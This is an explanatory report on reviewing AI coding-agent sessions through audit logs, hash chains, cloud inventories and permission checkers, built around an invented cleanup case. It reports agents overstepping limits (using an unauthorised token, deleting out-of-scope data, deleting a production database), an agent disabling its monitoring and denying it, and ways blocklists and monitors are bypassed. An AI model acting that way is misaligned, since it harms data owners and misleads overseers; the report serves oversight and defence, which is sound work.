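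For operational actions, Caper's most serious limit is that it can restore only its own container. It disables the network because it couldn't undo a request that had reached another system. In the cleanup example, the deletion would have failed during the trial run, and the report would have shown an attempt to contact the storage service but not the 14 objects at risk. The report might still have led to a block, because Caper also reports when a command reads a common kind of secrets file. To see the deletion itself, the team would have needed a copy of the storage for the agent to use in the trial run.

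Caper is fast and cheap enough for routine use. A typical decision took about 3 seconds, plus half a second for the sandbox if the checker allowed the command. Each SABER task cost $0.019, compared with $0.006 without approval.

### Comparing cloud inventories

To detect remote changes, a team can list its cloud resources before and after the session and compare the lists. The comparison shows which resources appeared or disappeared, whichever tool the agent used. It would have exposed the unwanted $375-a-month database on its first day. It would also have helped Grigorev, whose agent had to work out which resources were duplicates after the faulty run had mixed them with the originals.

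The lists need enough detail to show changes within each resource. A list of databases won't reveal that one of them has lost a table. No list will show that an agent read customer data or sent it elsewhere. The reviewer's credential also limits what the lists contain. If the credential covers only one of the company's cloud accounts, changes in the others won't appear.

An item missing from the list may still be recoverable. After the DataTalks.Club deletion, Grigorev's console showed no snapshots, but its event history showed a backup from the night before. A reviewer who finds something missing should contact the provider quickly, before concluding that it is gone. Railway, for example, keeps deleted volumes for only 48 hours.

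For the cleanup, an inventory of the storage with each object's owner would have shown that 14 objects were missing and that 3 of them belonged to another team. It would not have shown who deleted them or with which credential. The reviewer would need the storage system's own log to rule out that somebody else deleted those 3 during the same hour.

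## Audit logs and what they can prove

The storage system's log would show when each of the 14 objects was deleted and which credential the requests carried. It would not show that a coding agent sent the requests, what the developer had asked for, or whether anyone approved the deletion. A reviewer has to find those facts in other sources, some of which are much more trustworthy than others.

- A transcript is the session history that the harness saves: the user's messages, the model's replies, the tool calls and their outputs. It mixes the model's own text with text from other sources.
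- A tool-call log lists the calls that the model requested, usually with the decision to allow or block each one.
- An audit record has to come from something other than the model. A tool-call log qualifies if the harness writes it, though it is poor evidence if the agent can edit it afterwards.
- An explanation is what the model writes when somebody asks what it did, or why.

Even a tool-call log made for security records only the call itself. Prempti, which checks and logs Claude Code's calls before they run, records the command that starts a program but not what the program then does, according to CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software.

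### Is a confession evidence?

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. It responded with what Crane calls a written confession, listing the safety rules it had violated. Futurism warns that Crane's account isn't entirely reliable because it relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* links the agent's tone to the obsequiousness of consumer chatbots.

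A person's confession carries weight partly because the person remembers deciding and has something to lose by admitting it. The model had nothing to lose and, as far as anyone can tell, no reliable memory of its reasons. It had the text of the session and a question from an upset user, and a list of broken rules is a natural continuation of that text, whatever caused the deletion.

Some claims in an agent's confession are easy to check. Railway confirmed the deletion, and anyone with the project's rules can see whether they prohibited it, so the confession adds little on either point. It could also explain why the agent chose deletion, but nobody can check that explanation.

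Agents can also give false accounts in their own favor. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had removed a monitoring integration and then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

An agent's explanation is still worth reading for leads. If it mentions a file, the reviewer can look for the call that opened it. The text a model writes while it works can also provide leads. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on developers to log such reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Reasoning from before the deletion is better evidence than a confession because no accusing question had influenced it, but it is still the model's own account of itself.

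### What a record has to contain

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, the ability to determine whether an agent complied and who is responsible, from auditability, the system property that makes this possible. A team has to arrange for auditability before an incident. Afterward, it may be able to recover some of the information missing from its logs, as Nian and colleagues found in experiments, but not all of it.

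Here is a record of the deletion of one of the other team's objects in the cleanup example. All the values are invented.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:11 UTC | storage system |
| Session | s-4821 | harness |
| Responsible person | Dana, who started the session | harness |
| Credential | deployment token, ID 7f3c | storage system |
| Grant | release new versions; write and delete anything in the bucket | credential issuer |
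| Tool and arguments | shell; delete everything matching "login-*" | harness |
| Target | login-theme-0312.zip, owned by the design team | storage system |
| Approval and its basis | allowed without a prompt, by a saved rule for storage commands | harness |
| Result | deleted, no older version kept | storage system |

The credential field in a log entry should hold the token's ID, never the token itself. The entry must also show the permissions the token had when the agent acted, since somebody may narrow them before the review starts. It should specify whether the approval came from a click, a saved rule or a permission checker, because "approved" could mean any of these. It is also worth recording how many times the agent has used an approval, since an agent that retries or resumes after a crash can act twice on one click.

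Surapani and colleagues would also record what the tool returned and link each action to the information that led to it. In the cleanup, a link would connect the deletion to the earlier call that read the secrets file. They note that these links take the most resources to record.

Many existing logs lack basic fields. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers replayed recorded agent runs through an automatic monitor. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. General rules caught most attack chains but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the monitor lacked the fields it needed to tell the two apart.

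### Matching three logs

No single program in the example knows all nine facts. The harness saw one command with a pattern in it, while the storage system saw 14 deletions and never heard of Dana. To connect them, a reviewer can work backwards from the damage:

1. Take the time, object and credential ID of each deletion from the storage system's log.
2. Look up that ID with the credential issuer, to learn when it created the token, for whom, and with what permissions.
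3. Search the harness's log for a call that fits. If the storage system returned a request number and the harness kept it, the match is exact. Otherwise the reviewer has to go by time, network address and the pattern in the command.

Matching log entries by time is unreliable when several sessions use the same token or when two machines' clocks differ by a few seconds. A shared identifier is much more reliable. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can, with tracing switched on, pass one to the shell commands it runs and to MCP servers it reaches over the web. This helps only if the receiving program records the identifier, and a storage service may not.

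A missing entry can be as informative as a match, though it usually has several possible explanations.

- Suppose the storage system logged a deletion and the harness has no corresponding call. A script or scheduled job that the agent started earlier may have sent the request. So may a person or another session with the same token. It is also possible that the harness wasn't exporting its log at the time.
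- Suppose the harness logged a delete command and the storage system has nothing. The request may have failed on the way or reached a different account. The storage system may also not log deletions of single objects.
- Suppose the issuer never created a credential for this session. Then the agent got one from somewhere else. In the cleanup, the issuer would show that it had created the token months earlier for the release system, so the reviewer would know to look for the file it came from.

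The comparison depends on the logs being independent. If the deployment token also allowed changes to the storage system's log, an agent or attacker holding it could delete the objects and the record of their deletion.

### Hash chaining

Hash chaining makes later edits to a log detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value. The same text always gives the same value, and a changed text almost certainly gives a different one. In a hash chain, each record's hash depends on the record's content and the previous record's hash.

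In a toy hash chain simple enough to work out by hand, each hash is the last two digits of the new record's number plus three times the previous hash.

1. "Listed 14 objects" comes first, so the previous hash is 0. The new hash is 3 × 0 + 14 = 14.
2. "Deleted 14 objects" gives 3 × 14 + 14 = 56.
3. "Opened 1 pull request" gives 3 × 56 + 1 = 169, so the hash is 69.

Now somebody changes the second record to "Deleted 11 objects". Its hash should be 3 × 14 + 11 = 53, but the log has 56. If the forger corrects that too, the third hash should be 60, but the log has 69. To hide the edit, the forger has to recalculate every hash from that record to the end of the log. Even then, an auditor who wrote down the 69 somewhere else will notice.

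The toy function is too simple for real use because a forger could change the last record to "Opened 10 pull requests" and still get 69. With a real function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute like that.

Unless the auditor keeps a separate copy of the last hash, someone who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain from any point, or delete the most recent records and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend append-only storage and publishing hashes in an outside ledger, so that an attacker who takes over an agent can't erase the traces.

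Even a perfect chain proves only that nobody changed the records after the logger wrote them. If the harness falsely recorded "Deleted 11 objects", the chain would preserve the false entry. The chain would also be intact if the deletion never entered the log, and the reviewer would have to find it in the storage system's log. Shah and Kathrotia assume in their design that nobody has compromised the harness, and they concede that an attacker could steer the agent onto an unlogged route or flood the harness with events.

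Chaining adds so little time and storage that its limits are no reason to skip it. One system that Shah and Kathrotia cite added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Nian and colleagues measured a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that also checked each call before it ran.

### Information lost between calls

A complete, unaltered list of tool calls may still not explain a harmful action. Shah and Kathrotia argue that many failures happen while the harness moves information around between calls. They distinguish four places where it can be: the context (the text the model receives with each query), the session history, a memory that lasts across sessions, and the environment of files and servers. The harness moves information between them in eight ways:

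- bringing tool output into the context;
- loading instruction files and memories into the context;
- shortening the context when it gets too long;
- writing to memory;
- merging memories;
- acting on the environment;
- rolling back to an earlier state;
- handing part of the task to another agent.

Each transfer can let in unchecked content, lose information in rewriting, or restore only part of an earlier state. A partial restore happens, for example, when a model server keeps its stored calculations after the harness has cancelled a step. In one study, this leftover state changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, even though the cancelled text was no longer in the request.

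Compaction, which shortens the context, is the transfer most likely to matter to an ordinary user. The harness replaces a long history with a summary, which may omit the user's limits. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion, but not to act until the user told it to. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted user told it to continue but didn't authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the limit. Repeating the limit after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

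Across longer tests with many kinds of limit, the compaction methods kept only 17% of the limits on average. Keeping just the five latest turns preserved essentially none, while one OpenAI model preserved between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. Because results varied so much and most of the language models tested were small, the average is a poor estimate for any current product. For 126 limits that came from real GitHub issues, rather than being inserted by the researchers, no method kept more than 28.6%. A separate step that copied the limits out and attached them to the summary kept over 90%.

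If compaction drops a user's instruction from the model's context, a reviewer may think the model disobeyed it. For example, the transcript might show the user saying "don't delete anything yet", and the tool-call log might show a deletion an hour later. To learn whether the model still had the instruction when it acted, the reviewer needs a record of what the summary kept. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a hash-chained record at every transfer, listing what went in, what came out, where it came from and which checks it passed. For compaction, the record would list each of the user's limits as kept or dropped.

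### The test with 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia built software that writes these records and tried it on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless and included approved privileged actions, ordinary compactions and clean rollbacks. They put a known fault into each of the other 120, with 20 runs for each of six kinds:

- planted instructions with a false label of origin;
- user limits lost in compaction;
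- merged memories that no longer carried the restrictions on their source;
- an approval used again after a rollback;
- an incomplete rollback;
- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions or passed on untrusted content.

The new records were compared with a plain log of tool calls and with the format for AI programs in OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many products use to export logs.

| Log | Faulty runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Responsible step found |
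|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry format | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks | 91.7% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

Using the OpenTelemetry format led to 42 harmless runs being flagged, because it keeps no lasting record of approvals and approved privileged actions therefore looked suspicious. The fixed checks, which compare values such as hashes and identifiers, missed only limits that a summary had lost in paraphrase, and catching those required a language model. The links between inputs and outputs mattered most for finding the responsible step, and removing them lowered the success rate from 98.3% to 48.3%.

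The test's design favors the new records, since the researchers chose faults at the transfers their software monitors. A tool-call log can't reveal a bad summary if it contains nothing about summaries. So the test is good evidence that these fields are enough to locate such faults, and that common logs lack these fields. It provides little evidence of how often real agents fail in these ways, or how the records would perform on faults nobody planned.

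Finding the responsible step in ordinary logs is hard. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of multi-agent failures in which the best of three early methods identified that step in only 14.2% of cases. That figure isn't comparable with the 98.3%, because the benchmark used different failures and its logs lacked the transfer records. Newer methods have done better by tracing dependencies between steps, but they must infer connections that a harness could have recorded.

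### What current products record

Most of the products below can supply a useful part of the sample record, but someone usually has to switch it on first.

Claude Code exports nothing to a company's log system by default. It keeps transcripts on the developer's machine and deletes them after 30 days unless someone changes the setting. When a company turns on event export, the events leave out prompt text and tool call arguments. If an agent deleted files during a cleanup, the log would show a successful shell call and its duration, but not the command. Another setting adds the full command.

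The events include the source of each approval, such as a one-time click or a click on "don't ask again". But everything that Claude Code decides without asking is labeled "config", which covers saved rules, company policy and the permission mode, and the event doesn't show which one applied. The events also have no field for the credential that a shell command used. The identity fields contain the developer's email if the developer signed in with a Claude account. With a plain API key, they contain only installation and session IDs, so the company has to add names itself.

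Claude Code also logs the time of each compaction and the approximate length of the context before and after. A reviewer can see that a limit set by the user might have been lost in a compaction at 13:40, but not whether it was. The company would have to log the full text of the requests sent to the model to show that.

OpenAI's Codex is similar. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry* (Vaughan, 2026) reported in March that OpenTelemetry export was off by default. *Codex CLI Observability with OpenTelemetry* (Vaughan, 2026) says that once export is enabled, Codex records whether each tool call was approved or denied, and whether the decision came from the configuration or the user. Codex also redacts prompts by default.

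GitHub has an advantage because it both runs its agent and hosts the code. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* explains that an audit log entry gives the action, the person who initiated it, a field marking the actor as an AI agent and, if the action came from a session, that session's ID. Enterprise owners can view 180 days of these events. GitHub therefore already does much of the matching between harness and target, but only for actions on GitHub, so the log would not contain the 14 deletions in cloud storage. Since July 2026, an administrator can also have GitHub send prompts, responses and tool calls to the company's own log system (GitHub, *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview*, 2026).

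On the target side, AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, has long recorded administrative operations, such as deleting a database, by default. It has recorded reads and deletions of individual stored objects only if the account owner turns on that logging, at extra cost. A team that keeps its build artifacts on AWS should check this setting before giving an agent access to them, because if it is off, an empty log doesn't show that the agent never read or deleted them.

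OpenTelemetry's AI format makes logs from different products easier to combine. It covers times, components and tool-call IDs. According to Shah and Kathrotia, it has no fields for how far the agent should trust a piece of text, how often the agent has used an approval, or what a compaction removed.

### Secrets, privacy and storage

The most useful details to log are also the riskiest to keep. If the cleanup agent typed the deployment token into its delete command, the setting that records full commands would copy the token into the company's log system, where more people might be able to read it. Anthropic warns that these details can be as sensitive as the session itself and advises companies to log them only in a system approved for such content. A company can filter out known secrets first, though filters miss the same kinds of secrets that secret scanners do.

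Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers as keyed hashes, so a reviewer can tell that two records refer to the same thing without learning what it is. The full text would go into a separate, encrypted store with its own access rules. In the cleanup, the reviewer could match the token across the logs without seeing it.

An agent's logs also record what employees do. Claude Code's export can include how long each developer spent typing and reading, along with the developer's email address. A security team does not need the timing data and can export events without the usage statistics. Prompts are harder to leave out because they are the best evidence of what the user authorized, but they may also contain things people would not want a manager to read. Vaughan advises companies to leave prompt logging off unless they have an explicit agreement on handling the data.

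Volume is a smaller problem if the records hold hashes and pointers instead of full text. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, so a session with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte. A company with a million such sessions a day would produce about half a terabyte, not counting the text the records point to.

How long a company should keep its records depends on how long problems take to surface. The bill for the unwanted cloud database, for example, arrived five months after Claude Code's default setting would have deleted the transcript. At least half of the repositories in Apiiro's study had exposed a secret for longer than GitHub displays audit log entries. A company can reasonably delete full prompts and outputs early and keep the short records for a year or more. One exception is text that an agent has saved to its memory. Shah and Kathrotia would keep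 the original for as long as the memory lasts, because a later session may act on that memory.

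## Carrying out a review of actions and credentials

Somebody has to turn these records into decisions. A security review of an agent session has to settle up to five matters:

- Accept an effect of the session, because it was in scope or because the people affected are content with it.
- Reverse an effect, if a copy of the earlier state exists and someone has the access to restore it.
- Revoke a credential that the agent, or anyone who can read its session history, should not have.
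- Change a grant that permitted more than the task needed, or less.
- Report an incident, if people outside the session have lost something or need to act.

One session can require all five. The reviewer can also use the list to judge when no further fact could change a decision, and stop there. For instance, a reviewer can replace an exposed password without finding out why the agent read it.

### Before, during and after a session

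A team can review the setup before anyone uses the agent, review risky actions during a session, and review the session after it ends. Only the setup review can remove a danger for every later session. A review during the session can stop a particular action, but the reviewer has little time and little information. After the session, the reviewer can find the facts in the logs, but any damage has already happened.

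The setup review should consist mainly of tests. The reviewer opens a terminal as the agent would, lists every credential within reach, and works out what each one permits. Then the reviewer uses the agent's account to try something it should not be able to do, such as deleting a dummy object that belongs to another team. This also tests the logs, all of which should record the attempt. Qu and colleagues note that the verdict in their own experiments can't account for anything the observer missed.

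Testing matters because a control can look right and do the opposite of what was intended. Sample code in Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, a copy of an OWASP guide, sorts actions into low, medium, high and critical risk and is meant to approve only the low-risk ones automatically. But the code compares the levels alphabetically, so "critical" and "high" come before "low". As printed, it would automatically approve deleting a database or transferring funds, but would require a person's approval to write a file. Testing the code with a dummy deletion would expose the error.

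A reviewer shouldn't count a list of forbidden commands as a limit on what the agent can do, though it may prevent some accidents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes ShellSieve, a program that used a language model to look for ways around 1,709 such lists from GitHub and tested those bypasses in a sandbox. Depending on the kind of bypass, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists failed.

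The harness can also have security flaws. Rashidi confirmed two in Claude Code, both since fixed, that took effect before the user had decided whether to trust a project. One let the project's code run, and the other could send out data, including API keys. The setup review should therefore check the harness's version, and people should open unfamiliar projects on a machine without valuable credentials.

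For the second moment, six national cybersecurity agencies advise in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. An agent that asks when it is unsure can still help, but it won't ask about mistakes it doesn't notice.

### The cleanup session, reviewed

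Dana, the developer in the cleanup example, has received a pull request with two changed lines and a message that the cleanup is done. All further details here are also invented.

A reviewer who reads only the diff would merge the two lines, and that decision would be correct based on the code alone. OWASP advises reviewers to examine every changed file individually and not to rely on the agent's summary, but a reviewer who did both could still reach the same conclusion.

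A full review starts with the scope. Dana asked for the login service's old build artifacts to be deleted but didn't define the scope, so the reviewer does so with Dana's help: objects in the staging bucket that are owned by the accounts team, are part of the login service, and are more than 90 days old. Of these conditions, the request included only the service and the word "old". If a deleted object failed only a condition that Dana added afterwards, it would be unfair to call the deletion a violation, and the lesson would be to write a better request.

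The reviewer next checks the targets. The storage log lists 14 deleted objects, 11 of which meet every condition. The other three belong to the design team and aren't part of the login service, so they were out of scope even under the original wording. The agent's command covered every object whose name began with "login-", including one of these three, login-theme-0312.zip.

The reviewer then compares need, grant and use. The task needed 11 deletions. The deployment token permitted releasing new versions and writing or deleting anything in the bucket, and the agent used it for 14 deletions. Each difference points to a decision:

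- Use beyond need is the 3 deletions, which somebody should reverse if possible.
- Grant beyond need is the rest of the token's power, which somebody should reduce.
- Need beyond the grant of the agent's own login is the 11 deletions it could not perform, which is why it went looking for a token.

The comparison covers only one credential, but the agent read a whole secrets file to get the token. If the file held three other credentials, including a database password, they are now in the session history and the model provider has received them, even though the agent never used them. The side effects would then be three deletions and four exposed credentials, counting the token.

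The reviewer matches the logs to confirm who did what. The storage system recorded the deletions at 14:02:11 under token 7f3c. The issuer's records show that this token was created months ago for the release system. One second before the deletions, the harness logged a single delete command with a pattern that matches all 14 names. A saved rule had allowed the command to run without a prompt. The reviewer also searches storage and the release system for anything else that token 7f3c did from Dana's machine, because the review would otherwise cover only damage that somebody had already noticed. The search finds nothing.

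| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Two changed lines | Accept |
| 11 deletions in scope | Accept |
| 3 deletions out of scope | Reverse as far as possible, and report an incident |
| 4 credentials exposed | Revoke all four and issue new ones |
| Token could delete anything in the bucket | Change the grant to adding new releases of the login service |
| Agent's own login could delete nothing | Change the grant to cover old staging artifacts of the login service, or leave deletion to a person |
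| Saved rule allowed storage commands | Remove the rule |

Dana wanted the 11 deleted objects gone, so restoring them would be pointless. But accepting the deletions doesn't excuse the agent for using the token without permission.

The storage system kept no older versions, so reversing the other 3 deletions depends on the design team. Perhaps the team can rebuild two of the objects from source but has lost the third permanently. The incident report should state any permanent loss plainly and reach the design team before someone there looks for the file.

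The order of the remaining steps matters because the release system still uses the token. If there is no sign of further misuse, the team can install a replacement first and then revoke the old token. If the log shows requests from an unknown address, the team should revoke the old token immediately, even though this will halt releases.

### How many errors get past a checker

The cleanup was one session, but a company may run thousands. Suppose its agents take 10,000 actions in a week, and 20 are out of scope while the other 9,980 are acceptable. A permission checker reviews every action, with the 0.4% false-block rate and 17% miss rate that Anthropic published in March 2026.

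- False blocks: 0.004 × 9,980 = about 40.
- Misses: 0.17 × 20 = 3.4, so 3 or 4.

Yang and colleagues found a miss rate of 54% for Claude Code on ambiguous requests. At that rate, with everything else the same, the number of misses rises to 0.54 × 20 = 10.8, or about 11.

| | 17% miss rate | 54% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions blocked | 16.6 | 9.2 |
| Out-of-scope actions allowed | 3.4 | 10.8 |
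| Acceptable actions blocked | 39.9 | 39.9 |
| Share of blocks that were justified | 29% | 19% |

A person could read all the blocked actions in an afternoon, but the misses are among the more than 9,900 allowed actions. A random sample of 100 allowed actions has about a 3% chance of including at least one miss in the first case and 10% in the second. Random sampling can help estimate how often misses occur, but it is a poor way to find the individual misses.

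The figures are only illustrative, because the published rates come from different test sets. Anthropic measured its two rates on actions from real use, while the 54% comes from only 24 out-of-scope actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks. That rate also varied between runs. The checker missed 13 of the 24 actions the first time, but when Yang and colleagues sent it the same actions again, it missed 10 in one repeat and 16 in another. Those rates would mean 8 to 13 misses among the 20 actions here.

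Combining 54% with 0.4% also overstates the checker's performance. In one of the repeat tests, it blocked 42% of the authorized actions. At that rate, it would wrongly block about 4,200 actions a week, which no team would tolerate. Ordinary work wouldn't produce that many false blocks, because most tool calls are much less ambiguous than those in the test. A company that wants a forecast has to measure both rates on its own agents' actions.

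### Choosing what a person must examine

A checker already selects the actions that look suspicious, so a person who does the same will mostly repeat its work. It makes more sense for the person to select actions by how much harm a mistake would do. The team can judge this with four questions, most of which it can answer from facts about the target and the credential, without guessing at the agent's intentions.

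- Reversibility: could the team undo the action without anyone else's help?
- Reach: does the action affect something that the session didn't create and the user doesn't own?
- Sensitivity: does it read secrets or personal data, or send internal data somewhere new?
- Novelty of the credential: is this the first time an agent has used this credential for this kind of task?

A case outside software shows why a review should consider an action's reach separately. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and could not reverse the change. The harm was small, so a rule based only on severity would allow the action, but the person removed had no part in the session and no way to object. The agency advises human review particularly where an agent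 may interact with third-party services or other users.

These answers combine into one rule. A person approves an action before it runs if the team couldn't undo it and it affects more than the user's own resources, or if it sends sensitive data to a new destination. A person reads the session the same day if the agent read a secret or used an unfamiliar credential. The checker and the sandbox handle the rest, except for a small random sample that people review to measure error rates.

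In the cleanup, the agent would have set off this rule three times: when it read the secrets file, when it first used the deployment token, and when it tried to delete objects that the storage system could not restore. Of the four questions, the credential question adds the least review work because an agent that uses the same two logins every day almost never triggers it. But the harness often can't identify which credential a command carries, so the alert may have to come from the issuer or the target system. The alert can also come too late. At PocketOS, the first known use of the unfamiliar token was the deletion itself, so an alert would have helped only if Railway had held the request until someone responded.

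### Does this bring back approval fatigue?

One objection to this rule is that it produces more prompts and, judging by Anthropic's figures, people tend to approve prompts without reading them.

Greatly reducing the number of prompts is worthwhile but not nearly enough. If the rule selects 1% of the 10,000 weekly actions and ten developers share them, each gets ten prompts a week. Developers may well pay more attention to infrequent prompts, since Anthropic's testers did better early in a session. But even then, the testers let about five out of six dangerous commands through.

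More informative prompts, such as one that lists the 14 objects with their owners, should help more, but how much they improve people's decisions is uncertain because Anthropic's experiment didn't test them. A reviewer who reads the session afterwards doesn't delay anyone's work.

A team can also treat frequent prompts as a fault in the setup. If people have approved the same kind of request 20 times and never refused, they will learn nothing from another prompt. The team should either create a narrow permission that covers those requests, or take the credential away from the agent and have a person do the job. This is the strongest reply to the objection because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

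Finally, a team can test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a harmless request that they ought to refuse. The six agencies similarly recommend regularly assessing whether agents can get past safeguards, including human approval. Inserted requests add to reviewers' workload, and reviewers may learn to recognize them. They also can't prevent a team under deadline pressure from loosening the rule until it selects hardly anything for review.

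### What official and professional guidance asks for

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the most critical security risks of AI agents, with input from more than 100 experts. Two entries fit the cleanup: "tool misuse" and "identity and privilege abuse". *Agentic Security*, a set of slides by a co-lead of the list (Sotiropoulos, 2026), illustrates tool misuse with an agent that accepts requests to "clean old items" and deletes valid records. An attacker has tricked the agent in that example, and most of the other examples also involve attackers, but nobody attacked Dana's agent.

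The list is useful for the setup review because it gives a team failures to look for, most of them linked to an incident. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* highlights its principle of "least agency", which extends least privilege to autonomy by giving an agent only as much freedom to act as its task requires. The list is less useful for reviewing a finished session. Classifying the cleanup as "privilege abuse", for example, doesn't settle whether to revoke the database password. Sotiropoulos' summary of mitigations also includes "per-action approval", which in the example above would mean 10,000 prompts a week unless someone decides which actions need approval.

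OWASP's cheat sheet for AI-assisted coding is much more concrete and mostly covers the diff. It lists files that need a designated reviewer, such as build scripts and the instruction files that steer an agent, and calls for automatic checks that flag deleted tests. It also says that every change should have a human owner and that the audit trail should include the model version, which helps when a new model behaves differently. For actions outside the diff, it says teams should keep production credentials away from agents and "audit agent actions" after an agent has processed outside content. It doesn't explain what to compare the actions with, or which findings call for which response.

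The sample monitor in Y-Security's copy of OWASP's more general guide raises an alert at more than 30 tool calls a minute and also sets limits of 5 failed calls, 3 accesses to sensitive data and $10 in costs per session. A team can test these thresholds, but the guide gives no evidence for them, and the cleanup might have stayed below them all because it used a single delete command. The guide also assigns risk by tool name. The cleanup agent worked through a shell, so listing the objects and deleting them would have received the same rating.

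The six agencies, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published their guidance on May 1, 2026, and it comes closest to a review procedure. It covers all three moments, and several of its recommendations are specific enough to check:

- keep a register of agents and their keys, compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse any key that isn't in it;
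- give agents no write access to the logs;
- issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them;
- compare agents' reports with system logs, using several independent monitors;
- hold any request to delete logs until a person has approved it.

The last of these rules addresses one of the agencies' scenarios, in which someone asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow it. A reviewer can test the rule by making the same request.

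Other recommendations need definitions before organizations can apply them. The agencies want prior approval for network egress (traffic that leaves the organization's network), but a coding agent may download packages all day. They also want approval for deleting "critical records" but let each organization decide what is critical, and few people would have listed login-theme-0312.zip. The agencies tell organizations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they don't define levels for any of the three or set an acceptable miss rate for a checker or human reviewer. They generally advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, and deleting old build artifacts probably seemed to fit that description.

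Some of this vagueness is unavoidable in a document for everyone from software firms to power companies, but the research supplies little of the missing detail. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of agents' execution and found that none of those on access control dealt with out-of-scope actions during ordinary work, when the agent is not under attack. All the enforcement methods also relied on whoever wrote the policy being honest, and none addressed mistakes in the policy itself.

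A team therefore has to write its own tests. For the cleanup, "obtain approval for high-impact deletions" could become "if the bucket keeps no older versions, ask the owner before deleting any object this session didn't create". A program can check both conditions before the command runs, and a reviewer can check them again in the log.
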